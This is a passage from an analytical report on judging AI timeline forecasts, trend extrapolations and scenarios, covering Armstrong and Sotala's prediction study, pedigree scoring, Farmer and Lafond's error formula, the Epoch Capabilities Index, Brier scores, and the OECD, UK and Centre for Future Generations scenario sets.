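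Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates were within five years of the predictor's expected death.

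Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she traced the comparison to a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. Kurzweil and four others were in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a piece with the same title and said Grace could find it only because the data were public.

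Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's actual field:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He still saw a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", though he noted that the data were very sparse. But this window is 15 years wide, while in the original study 34 of 95 predictions, also 36%, fell in a ten-year window. The new figures therefore show weaker clustering, and the predictions of AI researchers outside the AGI field hardly cluster at all.

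For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and added some missing predictions, ending with 65. People predicting before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, too short a period to show that the predicted date keeps getting later.

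The study therefore supports only the conclusion that dated predictions of human-level AI varied enormously, and that many of those made before 2012 placed it about two decades away. It gives no reason to dismiss a forecast just because its date is twenty years away. It also has little bearing on the many current claims about the next two or three years.

### Scoring how a number was produced

Two numbers can look equally precise even when one is a measurement and the other a guess. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed a notation for this problem, called NUSAP, in 1990. The acronym stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, according to Mines Paris' *NUSAP*. The first three are the figure, what it counts and its range of error. Assessment is an overall judgement of the figure's reliability, and pedigree describes how people produced it.

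Researchers score pedigree on a matrix, usually from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives an example with four criteria for emissions data. To get a 4 on all of them, a number has to:

- measure exactly the quantity of interest (proxy)
- come from controlled experiments and large samples of direct measurements (empirical basis)
- come from the best available practice in a well-established discipline (methodological rigour)
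- agree with independent data when someone compares them (validation)

PBL's example is about monitoring data, but Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, found from four case studies that the method also works for complex models and for assumptions. It should therefore suit Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, the most influential of the compute-based models. Cotra uses estimates of the brain's computation to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need, then projects when developers will be able to afford it. Her median date was around 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s.

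The scores below are rough judgements for illustration, and a panel of experts could easily differ by a point or more:

| Input | Measured or assumed | Proxy | Empirical basis | Rigour | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past price of computing | Measured | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Future prices and spending | Extrapolated from measurements | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency | Partly measured, partly extrapolated | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
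| Computation done by the brain | Estimated indirectly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| That brain-like amounts of computation are enough | Assumed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging these scores would be a mistake, because the date depends on every input and the weak inputs affect it most. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the predicted date by decades. Better price data would do little to narrow that range. The extrapolated inputs have at least been checked against some evidence since 2020. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than Cotra had assumed, and she and others moved their estimates earlier.

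A low pedigree score reflects the limits of what anyone knows about a subject. Taking it as a sign of bad research is a typical misreading of the method, according to PBL. Cotra could hardly have measured how much computing power transformative AI needs before anyone had built it. PBL also warns that people tend to give high scores to numbers that they or their institute helped produce, so someone outside a laboratory should score the laboratory's figures.

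### Interested speakers and private evidence

The companies that invest most in AI also tend to make the boldest claims about when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues call this circular because the forecasts justify the spending, which in turn makes the forecasts look credible. They quote Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", from a March 2025 response to the US government's request for comments on its AI plans. Anthropic sells AI systems and was writing to influence policy. Both facts are reasons to look for support that doesn't come from Anthropic, though neither makes the prediction false.

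The bias extends beyond companies. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave roughly the same ones, with a typical difference of around a decade. The samples were small, but we would expect this pattern if people with surprising views were more likely to volunteer them. Critics have interests too. Yann LeCun, who argues that today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence, has proposed an alternative architecture.

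A laboratory's interests can also lead it to say too little. Sarma and colleagues think developers may be reluctant to share figures on how much of their research AI does, because competitors, regulators and the public might all react badly. These are the figures outsiders most need. Laboratories also see new models before anyone else and know about algorithmic improvements they haven't published, so an outsider who ignores everything they say about unreleased work will sometimes learn about progress late.

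Private evidence can reasonably change what a reader believes, but a claim that rests on it shouldn't be labelled a supported forecast, because that label requires evidence others can check. Suppose a laboratory announces that an unreleased model completes month-long software projects, and predicts that customers will have it within a year. If the laboratory describes the tasks and the success rate, the announcement is testimony from a source in a position to know. The record should read "forecast in form, evidence private" until an outside evaluator has tested the model or the laboratory has published its results. If the chief executive says only that he has seen astonishing things internally, the claim rests on bare authority.

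Testimony deserves more weight when it is specific, when outsiders have confirmed the speaker's earlier claims, and when it goes against the speaker's interests. OpenAI announced that it had reached its research-intern goal, and it also disclosed that people had to step in during more than half of its agents' successful longer tasks. Both statements rest on the company's own measurements, but the disclosure is more credible because OpenAI had an obvious reason to leave it out.

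## Testing whether an extrapolated trend supports a forecast

Suppose a laboratory has published its figures, an outside group has reproduced them, and they lie close to a rising line. The reader still has to decide whether the line supports a claim about 2029. Five tests help, in this order:

1. A resolution criterion, fixed in advance, decides whether the forecast came true.
2. The forecaster gives a probability or a range.
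3. The measure means the same thing at the end of the line as at the start.
4. The record is long enough for the distance the forecast looks ahead.
5. Someone has checked the method on data that played no part in the fit.

A claim without a resolution criterion or a probability is an incomplete forecast, however good its evidence. The remaining tests assess the evidence, and a claim that does badly on them is usually a weakly supported forecast rather than speculation.

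### Resolution criteria and ranges

*Forecasting AI Progress* recommends well-specified targets that people can evaluate without ambiguity. The forecast "The 80% time horizon will pass 40 hours by the end of 2027" doesn't specify who does the measuring, whether an unreleased model counts, or what happens if the measurer changes its tasks. "By 31 January 2028, METR will have published an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for a model that customers could use in 2027" would be better, but it would still need a rule for what happens if METR stops publishing.

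The forecaster then has to give a range and the probability that the result will fall inside it. If she gives only a single number, nobody can tell a near miss from a failure. The probability matters because a 50% range and a 95% range around the same number are very different claims. Readers should also check what a shaded band on a chart means, since it often shows only the uncertainty about where the fitted line runs, and future measurements will scatter more widely than that.

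### A measure that keeps its meaning

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied the costs of dozens of technologies and found it hard to get units that stay the same over time. Electricity is a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour doesn't change, although the cost of making power cleaner and safer still affects the comparison. Televisions are a bad case because they improved so much that the price of "a television" refers to a different product each decade.

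AI benchmark scores have a maximum, so a straight-line trend in them can't continue indefinitely. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, close to human experts' score of roughly 90%. If scores had kept rising at that rate, more than 14 percentage points a year, they would have passed 100% in 2024. Instead, according to Sarma and colleagues, many frontier models clustered in the high 80s. Because the benchmark had saturated, its flat scores after 2023 don't show that progress had stopped.

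Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the test. They also describe how Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversational style and submitted it to the LM Arena leaderboard, although it differed substantially from the version Meta released.

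Sometimes the benchmark itself changes. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of its hardest tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, but the two figures come from different sets of problems. The improvement was undoubtedly huge, but a forecast of "50% on Tier 4" could come true on one version before the other.

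#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One response is to combine many benchmarks, so that harder ones take over as easier ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does this with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together: a model gets a high score if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a typical model of that kind, the expected score is

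1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score is informative only when compared with another model's. Even then, a rise from 155 to 165 may not bring the same practical gain as a rise from 130 to 140.

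Epoch also recalculates old scores when it adds models and benchmarks. In an earlier edition, GPT-5.2 had 152.0 points and Gemini 3 Pro 154.0. In the edition of early September 2026, GPT-5.2 has 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.1, so the two have swapped places without either model changing. Anyone forecasting the index should specify which published score will settle the forecast, such as the first one Epoch publishes for a model.

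### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

An exponential trend is a curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic one, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Taking logarithms to base 2 of the time-horizon formula gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D.

The slope is 1/D, the number of doublings per month. Suppose models had time horizons of 1, 2.2, 3.8 and 8.5 hours at six-month intervals. The base-2 logarithms of these horizons are 0, 1.14, 1.93 and 3.09. The least-squares line, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points, has a slope of about 0.168 doublings per month. The doubling time D is therefore 1/0.168, or about six months.

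For this reason, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before looking for changes in the pace of progress. The ECI doesn't need this conversion because its frontier already rises in roughly a straight line.

A logarithmic chart makes large errors look small. A point one doubling below the line may be only a few millimetres from it, but the model has half the predicted time horizon. A close fit is also weak evidence by itself that the trend will continue. Many curves look straight over a short stretch and bend later, including S-shaped curves, which look straight early on and then level off.

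### How far ahead the record can reach

Farmer and Lafond worked out how quickly errors should grow as a forecast looks further ahead. They treat a technology's progress as a random walk with drift, in which each step adds an average change plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, and n is a shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in a random walk are permanent, so each year starts from wherever the last one ended, whereas a bad year in an ordinary regression is a temporary departure from the line.

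The forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes and extends it τ steps from the latest value. She can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks arrive after she makes the forecast. Their variances add up, contributing τK².
- Past shocks have distorted her estimate of the drift. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and because she multiplies it by τ, it contributes τ²K²/m.

The sum is K²(τ + τ²/m). She also has to estimate K from the same short record, which brings in a correction. Farmer and Lafond's exact result for the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, is

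(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

for m greater than 3. The correction matters little when the record is long:

| Past changes (m) | Steps ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/m | With the correction | Typical error, in units of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6.25 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 200 | 14.1 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, the error from the estimated drift is larger, and it grows with the square of the distance. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend forecast is weak once it extends further ahead than its record goes back. Collecting monthly instead of yearly data doesn't change this limit, because the estimated drift in this model depends only on the first and last values, and its accuracy depends on the number of years between them.

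Suppose a time horizon has doubled on average every six months for five years (m = 10), with shocks of half a doubling per six-month step, and now stands at 10 hours. The central forecast for two years ahead (τ = 4) is 160 hours, but Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% range of about 25 to 1,020 hours. That is very wide for a trend that would look regular on a chart. The assumed shocks are also fairly small compared with those in Farmer and Lafond's data, where technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily.

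### Checking the method on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past date using only the data available then, and comparing it with what happened. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five past changes in cost.

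The squared errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, much as the simple formula predicts, but were about twice as large. The formula's range should therefore be about 40% wider on the logarithmic scale. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which the simple random walk doesn't allow for, and an extended model that includes these runs matched the errors well. Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 past changes that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail.

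This is good evidence that technological trends can support forecasts with realistic error ranges. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the data measure costs rather than capabilities and none of the technologies could help to improve itself. Farmer and Lafond also used each technology's full record to decide which ones were improving. A forecaster in the middle of a trend doesn't have the full record, so she may be extrapolating a trend they would later have dropped. But their data include several clear breaks in trend, and their results include the errors those breaks caused.

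A trend can also last because people plan around it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who described his law as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. AI laboratories watch one another's benchmark scores in a similar way. But a shared target sustains a trend only while the companies can still find ways to meet it.

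#### One check on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It estimated the faster rate from data that ended in December 2025, so scores from 2026 can test it.

GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025 and has a score of 155.1. GPT-6 Astra came out 266 days later, on 3 September 2026. A trend of 15 points a year adds 10.9 points over that period, which gives a projected score of 166.0, compared with the 167 Epoch reported for Astra. An analyst working in December 2025 would have had the earlier edition of the scores, in which the highest was 154.0, for Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November. Extending the trend from that score and date gives 165.9, so using the re-estimated scores makes almost no difference to the projection.

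An error of about one point is small, and the check couldn't have detected a much smaller one, because Epoch's 90% intervals for the best models of mid-2026 extend about three points either way. But the result is evidence against a return to the old rate, which would have given about 161.

But choosing 3 September makes the forecast look more accurate, because a new record was set that day. The day before, the highest score in Epoch's table was 162.5, from Claude Fable 5, more than three points below the trend line. The record rises in jumps. A check that starts and ends with record-breaking models leaves out the flat periods between them, so a proper test would have fixed the date in advance.

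The same method would have failed badly if used in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 has a score of 126.2, and extending the line from there at the older rate of 8 points a year gives only 154 by September 2026, which is 13 points too low. Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023, which affect the older rate, are very uncertain. Extrapolation worked from December 2025 because the pace didn't change much over the next nine months. One success over nine months, from a record of about 20 months, is a reason to trust the line for perhaps another year, but we can't use it to predict whether the pace will change again.

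Epoch's more recent figure of 14 points a year since September 2024 can't serve as a second confirmation, because Epoch fitted it to data that include most of the same 2026 models.

### Scoring many forecasts

One outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may have been wrong or just unlucky. Her forecasts are easier to judge as a group. She is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events to which she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on.

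Calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen:

| Forecaster | What they say | What happens | Brier score |
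|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% for all ten | Five of the ten happen | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five, 20% for the other five | Four of the first group happen and one of the second | 0.16 |
| Cara | 100% and 0% for the same two groups | As for Ben | 0.20 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Cara separates the events as well as Ben does but scores worse because she is overconfident.

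A forecasting score also needs a baseline for comparison. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on forecasting 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, none of the models was right more than 52.6% of the time on events after its training data ended. Answering "no" every time would have been right 57% of the time. Without that comparison, 52.6% might look like slight skill. A trend forecast of AI progress should likewise have to beat a simple baseline, such as "no change" or "last year's rate".

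The models tested were GPT-5.4 and older ones, so the result is weak evidence of what the newest models can do. It does show that fluent explanations are a poor guide to accuracy. The models were much better at picking the method behind an advance from a list than at predicting whether the advance would happen. GPT-5.4 picked the right method 79% of the time.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

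The Forecasting Research Institute is building a record of this kind for AI with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts about AI progress. The answers sometimes vary widely. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts in 2025 gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. The 81% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 if AI solves one by then and 0.66 if it doesn't, and the 30% forecast will get 0.49 or 0.09.

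Forecasts with nearer dates can be checked sooner. The panel's forecast of the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 can't be scored until the year is over, but models have already passed its forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. In a 2026 report on what experts and superforecasters think about the future of AI research, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

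Scores that pass a forecast before its deadline are useful evidence, but a count made in the middle of the year will include too many underestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so a forecast that was too low can be shown wrong before the deadline, while one that was too high can't be shown wrong until the deadline arrives. Even good median forecasts should turn out too low about half the time. If progress in general speeds up, many forecasts will be too low together, so ten passed benchmarks may amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

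Forecasters who do well on near-term questions may not do well on questions about 2040, but near-term scores are still the best available check on their long-range forecasts. If a forecaster's one-year forecasts keep missing in the same direction, their fifteen-year forecasts shouldn't be presumed accurate.

### Auditing the procedure

When there are no results yet, a reader can examine how the forecaster worked. In *Global Warming: Forecasts by Scientists versus Scientific Forecasts* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong assessed the climate forecasts in a chapter on climate models from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They used 140 principles from research on forecasting, such as comparing a method with simple alternatives. They found enough information to judge 89 of the principles and concluded that the forecasting procedures violated 72 of them.

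There are good objections to this audit. Climate scientists replied that the IPCC publishes projections for different levels of emissions, not forecasts, so some of the principles don't apply. Many of the principles come from business and social forecasting, which have no physical laws to work from. Counting violations also gives a minor lapse in documentation the same weight as a fatal flaw in the model. The strongest objection is that the world has kept warming since 2007, as the models indicated it would. A procedure can fail most of an audit and still give a broadly correct answer if it captures the main cause.

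The audit is more useful for its questions than for its total score. For an AI trend, the most important questions are whether the forecaster chose the measure and starting date before seeing the results, tried other reasonable choices, and published enough for someone else to repeat the work. If moving the start of the trend by six months changes the forecast by years, the reader should know that before relying on the forecast date.

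## Testing whether an account of the future is an exploratory scenario

To test whether an account is an exploratory scenario, a reader asks whether it is coherent, whether each event could lead to the next, and whether it is one of several accounts. The tests for trends don't suit an exploratory scenario, because it has no outcome to score and no probability to check. A reader who knows how researchers put scenarios together can answer those questions more easily.

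### How researchers build a set of scenarios

Methods vary, but most include these steps:

1. Choose the question, with a date and a scope, such as how capable AI could be by 2030.
2. List the drivers, meaning the forces that could change the answer: chip supply, investment, public opinion and so on.
3. Pick the critical uncertainties, which are the drivers that matter most and could go either way. A driver that is important but nearly certain belongs in every scenario.
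4. Combine the possible outcomes of those uncertainties.
5. Discard the combinations that couldn't occur together, and write up the most useful of the rest as stories.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds on a 2023 exercise that followed these steps closely. Officials chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and cut the list to 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. In 2026 the officials added a sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, and rewrote all the stories. Since the experts chose for variety, a future missing from the set may be just as likely as one in it.

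The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, began with 25 parameters and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. These produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, too many to think through one at a time, so the staff looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128.

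A mistaken judgement about a pair is therefore a serious error. The staff ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research because they thought governments would make AI a security priority only if AI research was automated. But governments can also race because they expect a capability nobody has yet.

The staff also discarded futures that have both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is a multilateral agreement. A clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow American lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but both can hold if it is Chinese, at least on a literal reading, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. The exclusion therefore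 removes a Chinese lead of a year or more without any argument that it is impossible.

A scenario set may leave out a future for reasons other than inconsistency. The Centre left out futures in which there is no large-scale misuse despite powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It considers these futures plausible but less relevant to policy.

### A definition that works as a test

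*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) examined more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" and found more agreement than researchers' decades of complaints about the lack of a shared definition suggest. In the paper's combined definition, scenarios are about the future, refer to external forces, are possible and plausible, and take the form of a story or narrative description. They also exist in sets, prepared systematically so that the members are meaningful alternatives to one another.

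Spaniol and Rowland suggest turning the definition into questions that separate scenarios from other texts. One way to do that is:

| Question | What the text may be if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is it about the future? | An analysis of the past or present |
| Do forces outside the user's control affect what happens? | A plan or a goal |
| Is it possible and plausible? | Speculation or fiction |
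| Is it a story or a narrative description? | A projection or a list of assumptions |
| Does it belong to a systematically prepared set? | A forecast in story form, or a single illustration |
| Are the others in the set real alternatives? | One forecast with small variations |

The definitions come mainly from the "intuitive logics" tradition, which Shell helped develop and which treats plausibility as the measure of rigour. Other schools start from preferred or probable futures, and some of what they call scenarios would fail the six questions. That suits this report, which uses "scenario" narrowly to exclude predictions. But the definitions don't cover whether the author thinks one scenario in the set is the most likely, so the reader has to ask that as well. A company could write up high, medium and low cases as three stories that pass all six questions, and still intend the medium case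 as its forecast.

A text that fails one question isn't necessarily bad. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) follows AI development along a single detailed timeline. It fails the fifth question, so the reader would then look for what Kokotajlo says about how likely the timeline is.

### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four futures. In Progress Stalls, the best models of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. In Progress Slows, they handle well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. In Progress Continues, they do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction. In Progress Accelerates, they match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities.

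Hobbs and colleagues write that their scenarios are not predictions, and they assign them no probabilities. They combined a literature review, foresight methods and interviews with nine experts in computer science or robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A larger OECD expert group reviewed the results.

The set passes most of Spaniol and Rowland's test. Each scenario has a narrative, an explanation of how it could come about, arguments for and against its plausibility, and a historical analogue. The analogue for the stall scenario is passenger aircraft, which got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. Such an analogue shows that technologies sometimes stall after improving rapidly, which is enough to support a scenario but much too little to support a forecast.

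The stories are the weak point of the account by Hobbs and colleagues. Progress could stall because of technical limits, falling investment, public caution or government policy, and they don't choose among these causes. They accurately call their futures "broad scenario classes", because each class can cover many routes without giving the reader a single chain of events to check.

The four classes also differ mainly in the speed of progress, so readers may assume that the authors expect the middle of the range. The interviews add to this impression because the experts, when asked what performance they expected in 2030, described levels that fit Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Their answers are an incomplete forecast and need their own claim record. They come from nine selected people, who had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress and all thought a wide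 range of outcomes plausible.

#### Four curves from one doubling time

In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues take METR's time horizons and extend them in four ways. For software engineering they start from 137 minutes at 50% success and a doubling time of seven months:

| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 | For someone working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Growth ends at double the current length | 4 hours | Half a day |
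| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Just over a week |
| Progress Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 24 days | About 14 weeks |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over 18 weeks |

The last column is necessary because the annex's month includes every hour of the day. It is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work. But the narrative for Progress Continues describes tasks that would take a person "roughly a month". Most readers will take that to mean a working month, so the narrative and the curve don't quite match.

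A table in the annex gives 137 minutes as the longest task length observed, but the text gives 217 minutes for GPT-5. The 217 may be a slip, since 137 minutes is 2 hours and 17 minutes. The curve starts from the lower figure. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days, and takes 56 months at seven months per doubling.

The accelerating curve is the strangest of the four. Its doubling times shrink by a tenth each time, so their sum has a limit:

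7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

The formula fits infinitely many doublings into less than six years, after which task length would be infinite. That isn't realistic if taken literally, but it explains why the date is so sensitive to the assumed reduction in doubling time. The limit would be only about 23 months away if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and about 233 months away if each took 3% less.

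Hobbs and colleagues call the 10%, which nobody has measured, "relatively arbitrary" and show how other values would change the date of the top scenario. It would arrive in 2027 with 30%, but could arrive in 2034 with 3% and in 2037 with no acceleration.

Hobbs and colleagues assume that task length stops being a useful measure beyond one month, and their chart ends there. But they can get a date of 2037 only by extending the curve far past that point. Eleven or twelve years at seven months per doubling is about 20 doublings, which multiplies task length by roughly a million.

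The paper therefore contains several kinds of claim:

- The four narratives are exploratory scenarios.
- "If the doubling time stays at seven months, models will complete 24-day tasks by mid-2030" is a projection, and so is each of the other curves.
- The experts' expectations for 2030 are incomplete forecasts.
- So is the authors' own statement that rapid growth in the computing power used to train models to reason will "likely" reach a limit before 2030.

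Hobbs and colleagues describe the curves as one input among many, and the narratives don't depend on them, so a reader can reject the 10% figure and still find the Progress Accelerates narrative plausible.

#### A measurement above the plateau

The plateau curve was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. The OECD published the paper in February 2026, and the Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of about 12 hours for that month, three times the plateau's level for 2030. METR has since reported higher values. The 12-hour figure is also ahead of the other curves. Starting from 137 minutes in autumn 2025, the curve with a seven-month doubling time reaches 12 hours only in early 2027, and the one with 10% acceleration gets there about a month earlier.

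This comparison is valid only for software tasks at 50% success. The Government Office for Science warns that the figure doesn't imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work. The OECD's chart of the four curves uses 80% success, at which GPT-5 managed 26 minutes, so plotting 12 hours on that chart will exaggerate the difference.

Even so, four hours is no longer a plausible level of software ability for 2030, unless METR's figures are badly wrong. The broader idea of a stall is still plausible, since Hobbs and colleagues say progress could stay rapid through 2027 and then stop. Anyone who uses Progress Stalls today should raise its starting level and record the date of the change.

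### The UK and Centre for Future Generations sets

The UK's five scenarios follow three paths for AI capability. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. The officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 on the six uncertainties. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but they score 2 and 4 for labour displacement. People stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable in Augmented Growth, while AI replaces large numbers of office workers in Transformation Economy. Pairs like this keep readers from assuming that capability alone determines what happens to jobs.

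The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes progress fast and whether one developer or several control the most advanced AI. They include events for each period, which makes them much closer to stories than the OECD's classes are.

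| | OECD | UK | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4, with 8 variants | 5 | 5, with 2 endings each |
| Slowest future | Models stay near their 2025 level | Progress slows after 2028 | Progress flattens by late 2026 |
| Probabilities | None, because of uncertainty | Outside the report's scope | Considered and left out |

(Hobbs and colleagues themselves call two of their eight variants speculative.)

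The UK set has no scenario in which AI progress stalls. Even the lowest capability score means models substantially better than those of 2026, although Hobbs and colleagues say the evidence can't rule out a stall. One of the report's key findings is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase." This sentence is an incomplete forecast because it is about the real world, has no condition and uses "will", even though the Government Office for Science asks readers not to treat the findings as predictions.

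The word "likely" means something different inside a scenario. According to the Open Frontier narrative, AI "will likely provide a sustained increase to economic growth over the 2030s". That applies only to a world in which Open Frontier has already happened, so quoting it as the government's economic outlook would be a mistake. The claim record should therefore include where in the document a sentence appears.

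The Centre for Future Generations also makes a claim about likelihood after deciding against giving probabilities, since one of its takeaways is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". That claim needs its own evidence, because writing ten disruptive endings can't show that other futures are improbable.

The Centre for Future Generations also puts numbers in its stories, assuming that the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with both rates falling over time. It chose these rates to match the stories, so the graphs of the resulting projections aren't evidence for the stories.

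Because the stories have dates, readers can check their early steps. In Plateau, funding for massive data centres becomes harder to secure between mid-2025 and early 2026. The Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 as they built more AI infrastructure. This early part of the story looks wrong, although progress could still flatten for other reasons.

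Three groups found a similar range of futures plausible, which is some reassurance but well short of independent confirmation, because the groups overlapped. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, also gave the Centre feedback on its scenarios. The Centre took the first UK set as support for its own choice of method. A sentence about robots in the UK's Take-Off scenario matches, word for word, part of a sentence in the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario.

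### Should scenarios have probabilities?

None of the three sets includes probabilities. The main arguments for and against including them come from climate science. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. Its 2001 assessment combined such scenarios with climate models and projected 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming by 2100.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to climate scenarios being presented without probabilities. Policymakers could not tell whether warming of 5.8°C was about as likely as 1.4°C or far less likely. He argued that if the people who knew most about the scenarios didn't assign probabilities, users would supply their own, probably worse ones. He also showed that the apparent chance of dangerous warming depended on how someone combined the scenarios and models.

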